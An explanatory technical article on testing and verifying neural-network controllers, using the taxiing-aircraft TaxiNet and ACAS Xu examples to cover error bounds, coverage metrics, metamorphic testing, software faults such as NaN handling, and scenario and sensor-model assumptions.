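# Evaluating large neural-network controllers: threats, test assumptions and error bounds

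## What is a neural-network controller, and what is an error bound?

A neural-network controller is a neural network that reads sensor data and sets the actions of a machine, such as the steering of a car, the rudder of an aircraft or the joints of a robot arm. Engineers choose the network's layout, but they do not write rules for its behaviour. A training procedure adjusts the thousands to billions of numbers inside the network until its outputs fit a set of examples or score well in practice runs. An error bound is a stated limit on how wrong the controller's output can be, or on how likely a failure is, under listed assumptions. It can support a decision about whether the machine is safe enough to work near people, but only as far as those assumptions hold.

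### Once round the control loop

A common small example is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. Boeing developed an experimental system for this around a network named TaxiNet, and several research groups have analysed it or rebuilt the task with their own networks. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a version in which a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan with a camera on its right wing rolls down a runway at 5 m/s in a flight simulator.

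The camera is the sensor. Software crops each picture and shrinks it to 8 × 16 grey pixels, and those 128 numbers are the observation. The network turns them into two estimates: $p$, the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and $\theta$, the angle in degrees between its nose and the direction of the runway. A one-line rule converts the estimates into the action, a steering angle $\phi$:

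$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

The aircraft itself is the plant, the physical system that the controller acts on. Its position and heading one time step $\Delta t$ later follow from

$$p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi$$

where $v$ is the speed and $L$ is the distance between the front and back wheels, here 5 m. From the new position the camera takes a new picture, and the loop starts again.

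Suppose the aircraft is 5 m off the centreline with its nose pointing 10° outward, the camera takes one picture a second, and the network estimates both the distance and the heading error exactly. The rule gives a steering angle of −8.1°. One second later the aircraft is 5.9 m out, but its heading error has shrunk to about 1.8°, and within two more seconds it is moving back towards the centreline. If the network instead estimates the initial distance as 3 m, the steering angle is only −6.6° and the heading error a second later is about 3.4°, so the next picture shows the runway from a slightly different angle. Operation is closed-loop when the network's estimates affect its later inputs in this way. An open-loop test uses recorded pictures, so the second picture would be the same whatever the network estimated from the first.

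(The literature is not consistent about which box to call the controller. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reserves the word for the handwritten steering rule. But the steering rule is linear and so is the network's last layer, so Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, simply merged the two and got one network from pixels to rudder commands. It is simpler to call everything between observation and action the controller, or policy.)

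Written generally, with $x(t)$ for the state of the plant at time $t$ and $u(t)$ for the action, the loop is

$$x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), \qquad u(t) = \text{network}(\text{observation}(t))$$

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this notation, except that its controller reads the state directly. A camera adds a step that is much harder to write down. For a taxiing aircraft, $f$ takes two lines, but nobody has a formula for every picture that looks like a runway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) treats the camera step as a random map, because one position of the aircraft can produce many different pictures depending on light, weather and faults in the camera.

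### Weights, layers and ReLU

A network of the plain kind is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds constants known as biases, and passes each result through a simple function. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write layer $i$ as

$$V_i = \text{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i), \qquad \text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

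The weights $W$ and biases $B$ are the network's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without it, the network's layers would reduce to a single linear formula. Two ReLUs are enough to produce the absolute value of $z$, as $\text{ReLU}(z) + \text{ReLU}(-z)$, which no linear formula can do because the graph has a kink at zero. A few hundred ReLUs give a surface with many flat pieces. The effect of any one weight then depends on which other units are above zero at that moment, and no single weight represents an instruction such as "stay on the runway".

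The best-known small example is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and it scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The prototype has 45 networks. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives the layout of each as five inputs, six hidden layers of fifty units and five outputs. Each network therefore has 300 hidden units and 13,305 weights and biases, consistent with the figure of about 13,000 parameters in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022). Together the networks take up less than 3 MB, while the lookup table they could replace needs more than 2 GB.

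Controllers that take camera images have more parameters. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) examines a taxiing network that takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels and has on the order of 100 layers and more than two million parameters.

Robots that follow instructions in ordinary language need far larger networks. A vision-language-action model is a large network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) finds that most recent ones have between 3 and 7 billion parameters, with a newer group under one billion. Its examples include SmolVLA at 0.45 billion, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 at 3 billion and OpenVLA at 7 billion. GR00T N1.7 is more than 200,000 times the size of one ACAS Xu network. In *ScaleVLA* (November 2026), Yu, Liu and colleagues attached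 a trainable action module to a DeepSeek model with 552 billion parameters. Only some of those parameters are used to compute each action, because the model activates a fraction of them for each piece of input and ScaleVLA runs only the first 20 of its 40 language layers. Even so, ScaleVLA needs four data-centre processors and takes about 0.2 seconds to produce a batch of actions.

Most recent models for handling objects output a chunk, a short sequence of future actions, rather than one action per observation. In one of its simulated tests, ScaleVLA predicts 16 steps and the robot carries out eight of them before the network gets a new picture, so the robot cannot respond to anything that happens in the scene during those eight steps.

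### The network, the loop and the people

An evaluation can test the network alone. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this as a first step, using 11,108 taxiway pictures and three classes of aircraft heading. The network correctly classified 67.5% of the pictures from the first class, 95.7% from the second and 51.6% from the third. It is hard to tell from these accuracies whether the aircraft would stay on the taxiway. A network that misjudges the heading half the time might keep it there if the errors cancel out from one picture to the next, but might not if they are all in the same direction. Safe network outputs don't guarantee a safe system either. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a taxiing system in which every network output lies in the safe range by construction, but the aircraft model can still reach an error state.

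The second object is the closed loop, meaning the network and plant together. Păsăreanu and colleagues put their measured error rates into a model of the aircraft and its steering to estimate how likely the aircraft was to end up more than 8 m from the centreline, which is off the taxiway, or to turn by more than 35°. This approach requires a model of the plant, and any mistake in that model carries over into the result. One case study in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) is a robot arm for catching space debris. Some of its requirements appeared satisfied in simulation, and tests on a physical rig then exposed the limits of the hardware.

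People are part of the system too. Farrell and colleagues also describe a robot that hands a table leg to a human partner. The person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure must all be right before the handover, so a complete evaluation has to account for what people do with their eyes and hands. For the taxiing aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a guard that rejects doubtful pictures and, after several rejections in a row, could slow the aircraft or notify an operator. Whether notifying the operator improves safety depends on what the operator does next. With a vision-language-action model, the user influences the controller even earlier, because the user's instruction is part of the observation.

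### Three kinds of error bound

The simplest kind of error bound is a worst-case limit on the output: for every observation in a given set, the network's output differs from the right answer by at most some amount. For the taxiing aircraft, suppose the distance estimate is never off by more than 0.5 m and the heading estimate never by more than 2°. Then the steering angle is never off by more than 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 2 = 1.25°. The assumptions behind such a limit usually specify the set of observations and little else. *VeriX* (2022) considers taxiway pictures with pixel changes of up to 5%, and takes the result to cover modest disturbances such as a change of brightness with the weather. A skid mark across the centreline changes some pixels by much more than 5%, so the limit no longer applies. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved limits of this kind for the ACAS Xu networks.

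A limit on the reachable states applies to the closed loop. The reachable set is all the states that the loop can enter from given starting states, and the aim is to show that none of them is dangerous. Katz, Corso and colleagues computed one for the taxiing aircraft. They divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 small cells. For each cell, they found the smallest and largest steering angles that the network could output, which is an output bound of the first kind, and used the equations of motion to work out every cell that the aircraft could enter next. They repeated this step for all starts within 10 m of the centreline and 10° of straight ahead. The set of possible states shrank to a region near the centre of the runway within 16 seconds and stayed there.

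The method rounds outward at each step, so it can include states that the aircraft would never reach. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, points out that this overestimate grows over time because each step starts from the previous step's overestimate. A cell that the analysis fails to clear may therefore still be safe.

More assumptions are needed here. The equations of motion must be right, and they assume a constant speed of 5 m/s and wheels that do not slip. No formula gives the pictures, so Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a second network to generate them, using 10,000 examples from one 200-metre stretch of one runway. Their guarantee holds for the pictures this network can generate. They measured how close its pictures come to the training pictures, and left other weather and times of day to future work.

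The remaining kind of bound allows some failures but limits their probability. For example, Asaadi and colleagues estimate the probability that the aircraft stays within 2 m of the centreline. *SAVER* (2024) started the aircraft 5 m from the centreline with a 10° heading error and added random noise to every pixel. The aircraft did not meet the requirement, which was to be within 1 m of the centreline with at least 90% probability after taxiing 100 m.

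Statements like this often include two percentages that are easy to confuse. One is the probability of failure. The other is the confidence, which is needed because the first number comes from a limited sample. A 95% confidence bound comes from a procedure that gives a correct limit in 95% of the cases where people use it. The assumptions now include a claim about how often things happen. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of pictures stays fixed over time and that the test pictures are independent draws from it. A new airport or a wet winter can break the first assumption, and the analysis would not detect this.

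### What the parameters leave out

All of these bounds need a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must never do, and a list of the conditions under which it must hold. Neither comes from the network. In the work on aircraft taxiing, for example, groups checked much the same task against different limits on distance from the centreline. *SAVER* used 1 m. Boeing's main requirement, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, was 1.5 m. Asaadi and colleagues used 2 m, a figure that goes back to interviews with professional pilots. Păsăreanu and colleagues used 8 m, the edge of the taxiway, and Katz, Corso and colleagues used 10 m, the edge of the runway. An aircraft that drifts 1.8 m to the side fails the first two requirements and passes the other three. All five limits are reasonable, and nobody could recover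 any of them by inspecting the network's weights.

Sometimes the specification is wrong. One of the properties that Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked on ACAS Xu failed for 35 networks, but the behaviour behind the failures was later judged acceptable.

Inspecting the network doesn't reveal the test conditions either. ScaleVLA succeeded in 96.8% of trials on a standard set of simulated tasks in which the robot must follow an instruction. When Yu and colleagues changed the surroundings but not the network, success fell to 47.8%. Either figure is a fair description of the 552-billion-parameter network if it is reported with its test conditions.

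## Why are tests for code not enough for a learned model?

Aircraft makers had strict methods for testing software long before neural-network controllers existed. Under DO-178C, the guidance that aviation authorities accept for airborne software, engineers start from written requirements and link each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A unit test runs one small piece of the program and compares its output with the required value. Engineers then measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that these tests have exercised. If no test has run a line, a test or requirement is missing, or the line has no purpose.

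DO-178C requires more coverage where a fault could do more harm. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, it requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means that the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a taxiing aircraft must brake if it is on the ground (A) and either it is more than 8 m from the centreline (B) or an operator has pressed a stop button (C). The code is `brake = A and (B or C)`. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

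| Test | A: on the ground | B: over 8 m out | C: stop pressed | Brake? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C, and the outcome changes each time. Suppose the programmer inverted the button's signal by mistake and wrote `not C`. Tests 1 and 2 would still pass, and they would be enough to complete weaker kinds of coverage because together they run the braking code and produce both outcomes. Tests 3 and 4 would fail and expose the mistake.

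### One input covers all the code

The hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network, the collision-avoidance example with 300 ReLU units, need only a few lines of code:

```
for W, B in hidden_layers:
    for each unit i:
        z = sum(W[i] * v) + B[i]
        if z > 0: out[i] = z
        else:     out[i] = 0
    v = out
```

This code has one decision with one condition, and any input that makes some units positive and others not takes both branches. One ordinary input can therefore run every line and complete MC/DC. The safety panel at a 2019 workshop on autonomous systems, summarized in *Panel Summaries and Notes* (Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues), likewise noted that one test case can satisfy the code-coverage measures of DO-178C and reveal almost nothing about whether the network classifies its inputs correctly. Replacing all the weights and biases with random numbers would almost certainly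 leave the coverage report unchanged.

Tracing requirements to lines of code fails too. The braking rule has its own line, but no line or weight in the network implements "turn away from an aircraft close ahead". Khlaaf and Ryan point out in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* that engineers design how a network learns and leave what it learns to the data.

A tester could treat the on/off patterns of the units as the program's branches. With 300 units there could be up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, but most of them can never occur. The network has only five inputs, so the 50 units of one layer can cut any region of the input space into at most 2.4 million pieces, and six layers give at most about $10^{38}$. Running a billion tests a second since the beginning of the universe would still give fewer than $10^{27}$ tests. Each test runs one input and therefore covers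 one pattern, though some proof methods handle many patterns at once.

Even a tester with unlimited time would need to know the right answer for each input. Testers call a source of right answers an oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem. ACAS Xu is unusual because engineers can compare the network with the lookup table it could replace. For the taxiing aircraft, a flight simulator supplies the true position behind each picture. But several steering angles are acceptable for a car behind a parked van with a cyclist coming the other way, and nobody has a written rule that identifies them from the pixels. People can label a sample of pictures by hand, but the labels cover only that sample.

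A failed test also means something different for a learned model. In ordinary software, it points to a defect that someone can find and repair. Timperley (2024) analysed 221 bugs from seven robot software systems and found that the fixes usually took a few lines in a single file. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), which compares programmed and learned components under the car industry's functional safety standard, notes that a trained model normally has some error rate. The taxiway network that misclassified about a third of the pictures from one class did not have a faulty line of code for each mistake.

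The usual repair is to retrain, which can change every weight. Each weight affects the output for many inputs, so a change that corrects one picture can spoil another that the old network got right. Testers therefore have to run the whole test set again, and even then the results describe only the new network. (How much of the old evidence still counts after an update is a question for the release decision.)

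### Counting neurons instead of lines

Researchers tried to rescue structural coverage by measuring the network's units instead of its code. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). For a set of test inputs $T$ and a threshold $t$, it is

$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{\text{number of units whose output exceeds } t \text{ for at least one input in } T}{\text{total number of units}}$$

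*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes this as a variant of statement coverage, with units in place of statements.

DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and searches for inputs that activate new units and make the networks disagree. Disagreement partly solves the oracle problem, because at least one of two conflicting classifications must be wrong. If all the networks make the same mistake, the search misses it. Pei and colleagues also found that the full MNIST test set, 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits, activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three networks. Neuron coverage, the share of units activated, therefore does not reach its maximum straight away, unlike code coverage, and they concluded that it better measures how thoroughly a network has been tested.

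*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes several finer measures that came later. In k-multisection coverage, the tester records the range of each unit's outputs on the training data, divides the range into $k$ sections and counts how many sections the test inputs reach. If a unit's outputs ran from 0 to 4 in training and $k$ is 4, test outputs of 0.3, 0.7 and 2.5 reach two of the four sections, or 50%. An output of 5.1 lies outside the range and counts towards boundary coverage instead. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a version of MC/DC, one form of which checks whether a change of sign in one unit can by itself change the sign of a unit in the next layer. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, built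 a tool that computes all of these measures and tried it on TaxiNet, among other networks.

The analogy between code coverage and neuron coverage is weak. A fault in a line of code stays hidden until a test runs that line. In a network, every input passes through every layer, and errors usually come from many weights acting together. If each of the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network can be activated, then 300 inputs, one chosen for each unit, are enough for 100% neuron coverage. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that neurons lack the clear meaning of program variables, so coverage measures borrowed from software may be unrelated to the property under test.

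Experiments also suggest that higher neuron coverage does not make a test set better. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) took existing algorithms that alter an input until the network fails and raised coverage by adding a term that rewards more varied activity in the units. Test sets with higher coverage found fewer defects, had less natural-looking inputs and produced answers that were spread less evenly over the classes. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had as its main finding that coverage is only weakly correlated with robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer.

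*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still uses the analogy. It starts from the idea that testers are more likely to find a program's problems if they run more of its statements, and it proposes using neuron activity to judge whether inputs have covered all possible cases. This proposal is hard to accept when a network as small as an ACAS Xu one can have up to $10^{38}$ activity patterns. It is not yet known whether any of the coverage measures reliably predicts which test sets will find faults. A high score is poor evidence that a controller is safe, though a low score may still be a useful hint that the test set lacks variety.

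### Testing relations between answers

Metamorphic testing avoids the oracle problem in a different way. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer for any picture, only how the answers for two related pictures should compare. Take a car's camera picture $x$ and add artificial fog to get $x'$. The road has the same shape in both, so the steering angle should be nearly the same:

$$|\phi(x) - \phi(x')| \le \varepsilon$$

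The specification can determine the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Suppose one angle is ideal for both pictures and the specification allows an error of up to 1°. Two acceptable answers can then differ by up to 2°, so $\varepsilon$ is 2°. If the network steers 4.0° to the left on the clear picture and 3.6° to the left on the foggy one, the test passes. If it steers 1.5° to the right on the foggy picture instead, the answers differ by 5.5° and at least one of them must violate the specification, but the tester doesn't know which.

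A pass proves much less, because a network that steers straight ahead for every picture satisfies the fog relation. A second relation can catch some of these networks, such as one requiring the car to steer further left when a bend to the left is added. It is also easy to write a false relation. Mirroring a picture should reverse the steering angle on an empty road, but on a two-way street the mirrored traffic drives on the wrong side. The taxiing Cessna's camera is on its right wing, so it would never take the mirrored picture. Fog can also be thick enough to hide the road, and the car should then slow down rather than drive as it would in clear air.

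Testers can generate many such pairs automatically. The 2018 survey describes work by Tian and colleagues, who applied image transformations to test networks for autonomous driving and used neuron coverage to choose among the transformations. The doubts about neuron coverage concern how testers choose pictures and don't affect the relation, because a 5.5° disagreement is a fault however the tester found it.

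### Covering the conditions of use

Coverage can also refer to the data. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, the general guidance that Khlaaf and Ryan's page expands, calls for evidence about every defined operating scenario and for test data kept separate from the learning data. An evaluator might count how many of the 36 combinations of four kinds of weather, three levels of light and three runway surfaces have test pictures. Including five airports raises the number of combinations to 180. The pictures that Katz, Corso and colleagues took from a single stretch of runway would cover very few of these.

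Separating test data from learning data is harder than it looks. If the test set is made from every second frame of a video, it shares no frames with the learning data but still tests little beyond memory, because consecutive frames are almost identical. Holding out whole journeys or whole airports is safer.

A table of conditions can only contain factors that somebody thought of. If nobody listed skid marks, tests can cover 100% of the table without including them. Humphrey and colleagues' safety panel regarded this problem as unsolved, since it is difficult to know whether the amount, variety and quality of the data cover all the cases a system might meet. One family of measures, surprise adequacy, is meant to work without a list. *There is Limited Correlation* describes it as scoring a test input by how surprising it is compared with the training set, for example by estimating how likely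 such an input would be. This can direct testers to unusual pictures, but some of those may be pictures that no camera will ever record.

### Faults in the surrounding code

Ordinary software testing is still necessary, because a controller depends on code that reads sensors, resizes pictures, loads weights and sends commands to motors. One often-repeated example is a not-a-number error that caused uncontrolled acceleration. Khlaaf and Ryan use it to show that errors in supporting software can affect a learned model, and they credit a study of robot navigation bugs by Sotiropoulos and colleagues. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, make nearly the same claim but credit a different paper, which is the correct source.

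*Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes five years of feeding exceptional values into 17 robots and robot software systems. One such value is NaN, or not-a-number, which a computer stores when a calculation has no valid result, such as zero divided by zero. Every ordinary greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. One robot's software compared the current speed with a limit. When the speed was NaN, "speed > limit" was false, so the software never treated the robot as too fast, and the robot sped up indefinitely. The account mentions no neural network, so while it is good evidence about ordinary code near the motors, it provides none about how errors spread through a learned model.

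The same mistake can affect steering. *LLMSec-AV* (2026), a catalogue of software weaknesses in autonomous vehicles, includes a code example that limits the steering angle with two comparisons, one for each side. NaN passes both and reaches the actuator. The Drive's *why that autonomous race car crashed straight into a wall* describes a crash that may have had a similar cause. According to one of the team's engineers, the steering signal apparently became NaN during a preparatory lap and the steering locked fully to the right. The acceleration command still worked normally when the car got permission to race.

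A network can make such an error harder to see. In the ReLU code above, suppose one of the five sensor values is NaN. Every sum in the first layer is then NaN, because even zero times NaN is NaN. Each comparison `z > 0` is false, so every unit in that layer outputs 0. The network's output then depends only on its biases, so it produces the same ordinary-looking advisory wherever the other aircraft is. (Some numerical libraries pass NaN through a ReLU instead, which is easier to notice.) A unit test can catch this error because the right response is known. The software must reject the value before the network uses it.

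Hutchison and colleagues analysed more than 150 bugs and found that simple checks of this kind could have prevented many of them. Checking single values would have prevented 58, and checking that related values agreed would have prevented 40. Only 14 would have escaped both checks. One bad value in one field of one message was enough to trigger about 42% of the bugs.

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, finds other faults. Bloomfield and colleagues applied a commercial analyser to the C and C++ code of YOLO, a widely used network for recognising objects. The analyser reported possible divisions by zero in the training code, memory leaks and many unchecked releases of memory, which could lead the program to load wrong but plausible weights. They add that Python, the usual language for machine learning, has almost no comparable tools. Overflow errors can still occur in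 Python programs, contrary to their statement, because Python's numerical libraries are mostly compiled code with fixed-size numbers.

Engineers can also introduce faults when they move a network from the training computers to the vehicle. A training program may scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 while the vehicle's software supplies values from 0 to 255. The vehicle's processor may also need quantised weights (weights rounded to fewer digits). With 256 levels between −1 and 1, each weight can be off by up to about 0.004, so a unit that adds 50 weighted inputs of size up to 1 can be off by up to about 0.2. An error of that size matters if the best advisory leads by 0.1 points, but not if it leads by 3.

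*Scalpel* (2025) looked for such faults in deep-learning software for cars. Ten of the 21 bugs that produced NaN or inconsistent results came from mismatched implementations. The car version had lost support for settings that other frameworks commonly use, so converted models no longer computed the same thing. The rest came from precision errors and randomness. One crash came from a combination of software versions that the official documentation listed as supported.

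Engineers can test for all of these conversion faults by using the original network's output as an oracle. They can run the same recorded pictures through the training software and the vehicle's computer and compare the numbers at each stage. If the numbers agree within a small tolerance, the conversion worked, but the original network may still perform poorly.

### Data, model, code and machine

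Testers therefore need to check the data for wrong labels, missing conditions and overlap between the training and test sets. They need to test the trained model on held-out data and metamorphic relations, and report error rates or bounds, because a perfect score is rarely achievable. The surrounding code still needs the full set of traditional methods, which are requirements, unit tests, structural coverage, static analysis and tests with bad inputs.

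The fourth object is the integrated system, running on its real hardware or a close simulation. Bensalem and colleagues stress that hazards can arise without any malfunction, from performance limits or an incomplete specification. The car industry has a separate standard for these hazards, ISO 21448. A camera, a network and a speed limiter may each pass their own tests and still fail together. Timperley found that failures in robot software typically spread across several components, even when the repair is small.

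Some faults appear only after the system has been running for a while or in a particular mode. Hutchison and colleagues could classify 133 of their bugs by what triggered them, and 74 of those needed earlier messages to start the system up, later messages to let a bad value propagate, or both. One vehicle broke its speed limit only in reverse, because the software compared a negative speed with a positive limit. In another test, a bad value could drive a robot arm into its own base. The developers dismissed that report because they thought the input was implausible. A few weeks later they accidentally triggered the fault on the real robot, and the arm badly damaged an expensive tool at its tip.

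## What must tests assume about sensors and the environment?

The developers who dismissed the robot-arm report had assumed that a particular input would never reach the arm. Every test of a controller depends on similar assumptions about the sensors' output and their surroundings. Most assumptions about the surroundings belong in the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. For an automated car, these include road type, geographic area, speed range, weather and time of day. If the domain covers only motorways in daylight, the developer need not show that the car can cope with an unlit village street, but must make sure that it never drives itself on one.

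### From operating conditions to test cases

A phrase such as "city streets, day and night, wet or dry" is not enough to set up a test. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) proposed three levels of detail for turning such a description into a test. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, a logical scenario gives it parameters with ranges, and a concrete scenario picks one value from each range. Testers can run only concrete scenarios. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) calls a concrete scenario with pass and fail criteria a test case. According to *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024), one advantage of this approach is that testers can trace each concrete scenario back to the use case it came from. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated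 Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that used a UN regulation to specify logical scenarios for a lane-keeping system.

Take the functional scenario "a pedestrian crosses the street at night in front of the car". The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Parameter | Range in the logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the car | 30 to 60 km/h | 50 km/h |
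| Distance ahead when the pedestrian steps out | 10 to 60 m | 25 m |
| Walking speed | 0.8 to 2 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Light reflected by clothing | 5 to 80% | 10% |
| Street lighting | lit or unlit | unlit |
| Road surface | dry or wet | dry |

The car passes if it stops before it reaches the pedestrian's path. Suppose it takes 0.5 seconds to detect the pedestrian and start braking, and then slows by 6 m/s every second. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, it needs

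$$13.9 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 23 \text{ m}$$

and stops with 2 m to spare. On a wet road, where it might slow by only 4 m/s every second, it needs 31 m and fails. Ten values for each of the four numerical parameters, with two kinds of lighting and two surfaces, already give 40,000 concrete scenarios, and finer steps give as many as the tester likes. (The pedestrian here walks at the same speed whatever the car does. Real pedestrians react, which calls for further assumptions.)

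To turn test results into an overall failure rate, the evaluator also needs a probability for each combination of conditions $c$:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_c P(c)\, P(\text{failure} \mid c)$$

Suppose 20% of night crossings happen on wet roads and 25% on unlit ones, and the two are independent.

| Conditions | Share of crossings | Failure rate in tests | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
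| Dry, lit | 60% | 0.01% | 0.006% |
| Dry, unlit | 20% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Wet, lit | 15% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Wet, unlit | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |

The total is about 0.31%, and more than four fifths of it comes from the rarest combination. Suppose that the rainiest part of the service area has few street lamps, so that half of the wet crossings happen on unlit roads. Wet roads still account for 20% of crossings and unlit roads for 25%, but the share that is both wet and unlit doubles to 10%. The overall failure rate rises to 0.54%, although the controller and its test results are the same. The share of crossings in each combination has to come from weather records, traffic counts or recordings of ordinary driving. An evaluator who has only separate figures for rain and for lighting can't tell which total is right.

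### What a sensor model has to state

A scenario describes the world, and a sensor model describes what the controller receives from it. The model has to cover at least:

- noise, or random variation in each reading. Night pictures are noisier than daytime ones because the camera collects less light, so a single noise level can't be right for the whole domain.
- delay between an event and the arrival of the picture. At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.2 seconds means that the car is 2.8 m further on than the picture shows.
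- dropped frames, and what the software does about them. If it repeats the last picture, a walking pedestrian appears to stand still.
- calibration drift, a slow change in how the sensor sits or responds. If a camera turns by 1°, an object 30 m ahead appears to move sideways by half a metre.
- weather. Fog reduces contrast everywhere, while a raindrop on the lens blurs one part of every picture until it runs off.
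- correlation, which means that an error in one frame or sensor makes an error in the next frame, or in another sensor, more likely.

(Someone who deliberately interferes with a sensor is a separate threat, and needs a different kind of model.)

Errors of the same size can have very different effects. Suppose the taxiing aircraft's network misjudges the heading by 1° in a random direction each time. The steering corrections mostly cancel out. If the camera has slipped in its mount and every estimate is 1° too high, they don't. The aircraft settles where the steering rule gives an angle of zero while its true heading is straight:

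$$-0.74\,p - 0.44 \times 1 = 0, \qquad p \approx -0.6 \text{ m}$$

It will then taxi 0.6 m to one side of the centreline indefinitely, which is 40% of the 1.5 m that Boeing's requirement allowed.

The same problem affects error rates. Suppose a car's perception fails on 10% of frames. If the failures are independent, the probability that five given frames in a row all fail is $0.1^5 = 0.00001$. Suppose instead that fog covers 10% of the driving, and perception fails on every frame in fog and on none in clear air. The error rate is still 10%, but the probability of five failures in a row is close to 0.1, ten thousand times higher. Most real cases probably lie in between. If each failure is followed by another 80% of the time, the probability is $0.1 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.04$. At ten frames a second, five frames last half a second, in which the car travels another 7 m, more than the 2 m that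 the car in the dry-road test had to spare.

A test set of shuffled still images gives an error rate of 10% in all of these cases. To tell them apart, testers have to keep the frames of each recording in order and measure how long each run of errors lasts. They also need recordings from many separate periods of fog, because a thousand frames from one foggy morning are closer to one independent observation than to a thousand.

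A second sensor helps less than it seems to if both sensors fail for the same reason. If a camera and a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) each miss a pedestrian 1% of the time and their errors are independent, they miss together 0.01% of the time. If heavy rain causes all the misses in both sensors, they miss together 1% of the time.

Safety mechanisms often depend on independence too. In the taxiing study by Păsăreanu and colleagues, the guard that rejects doubtful pictures accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 test pictures, or 82.1%. Their model treats each retry as an independent draw with the same chance of success, so three rejections in a row have a probability of $0.179^3$, or about 0.6%. If a cause such as fog persists through all three pictures, that probability can be as high as 17.9%, and the aircraft could slow down or call the operator about thirty times as often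 as the model predicts.

### Three ways to represent the taxiway camera

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) points out that image-based controllers share a general problem: there is no formula for the camera's pictures. Analysts who want to prove properties of the closed loop therefore replace the camera with something simpler. The taxiing aircraft has been the main test case for several of these replacements.

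#### A table of perception errors

Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network together with a table of how often the network makes each mistake. For the three classes of heading, the counts were:

| True class | Estimated 0 | Estimated 1 | Estimated 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| 1 | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| 2 | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by the total of its row gives a probability. When the true class is 0, for example, the network estimates 1 with probability 2,139/7,035 = 30.4%. Write $\alpha(s, y)$ for the probability of estimate $y$ in state $s$, $g$ for the steering rule and $f$ for the equations of motion. The probability that the aircraft moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ in one step is

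$$P(s, s') = \sum_y \alpha(s, y)\,[\,f(s, g(y)) = s'\,]$$

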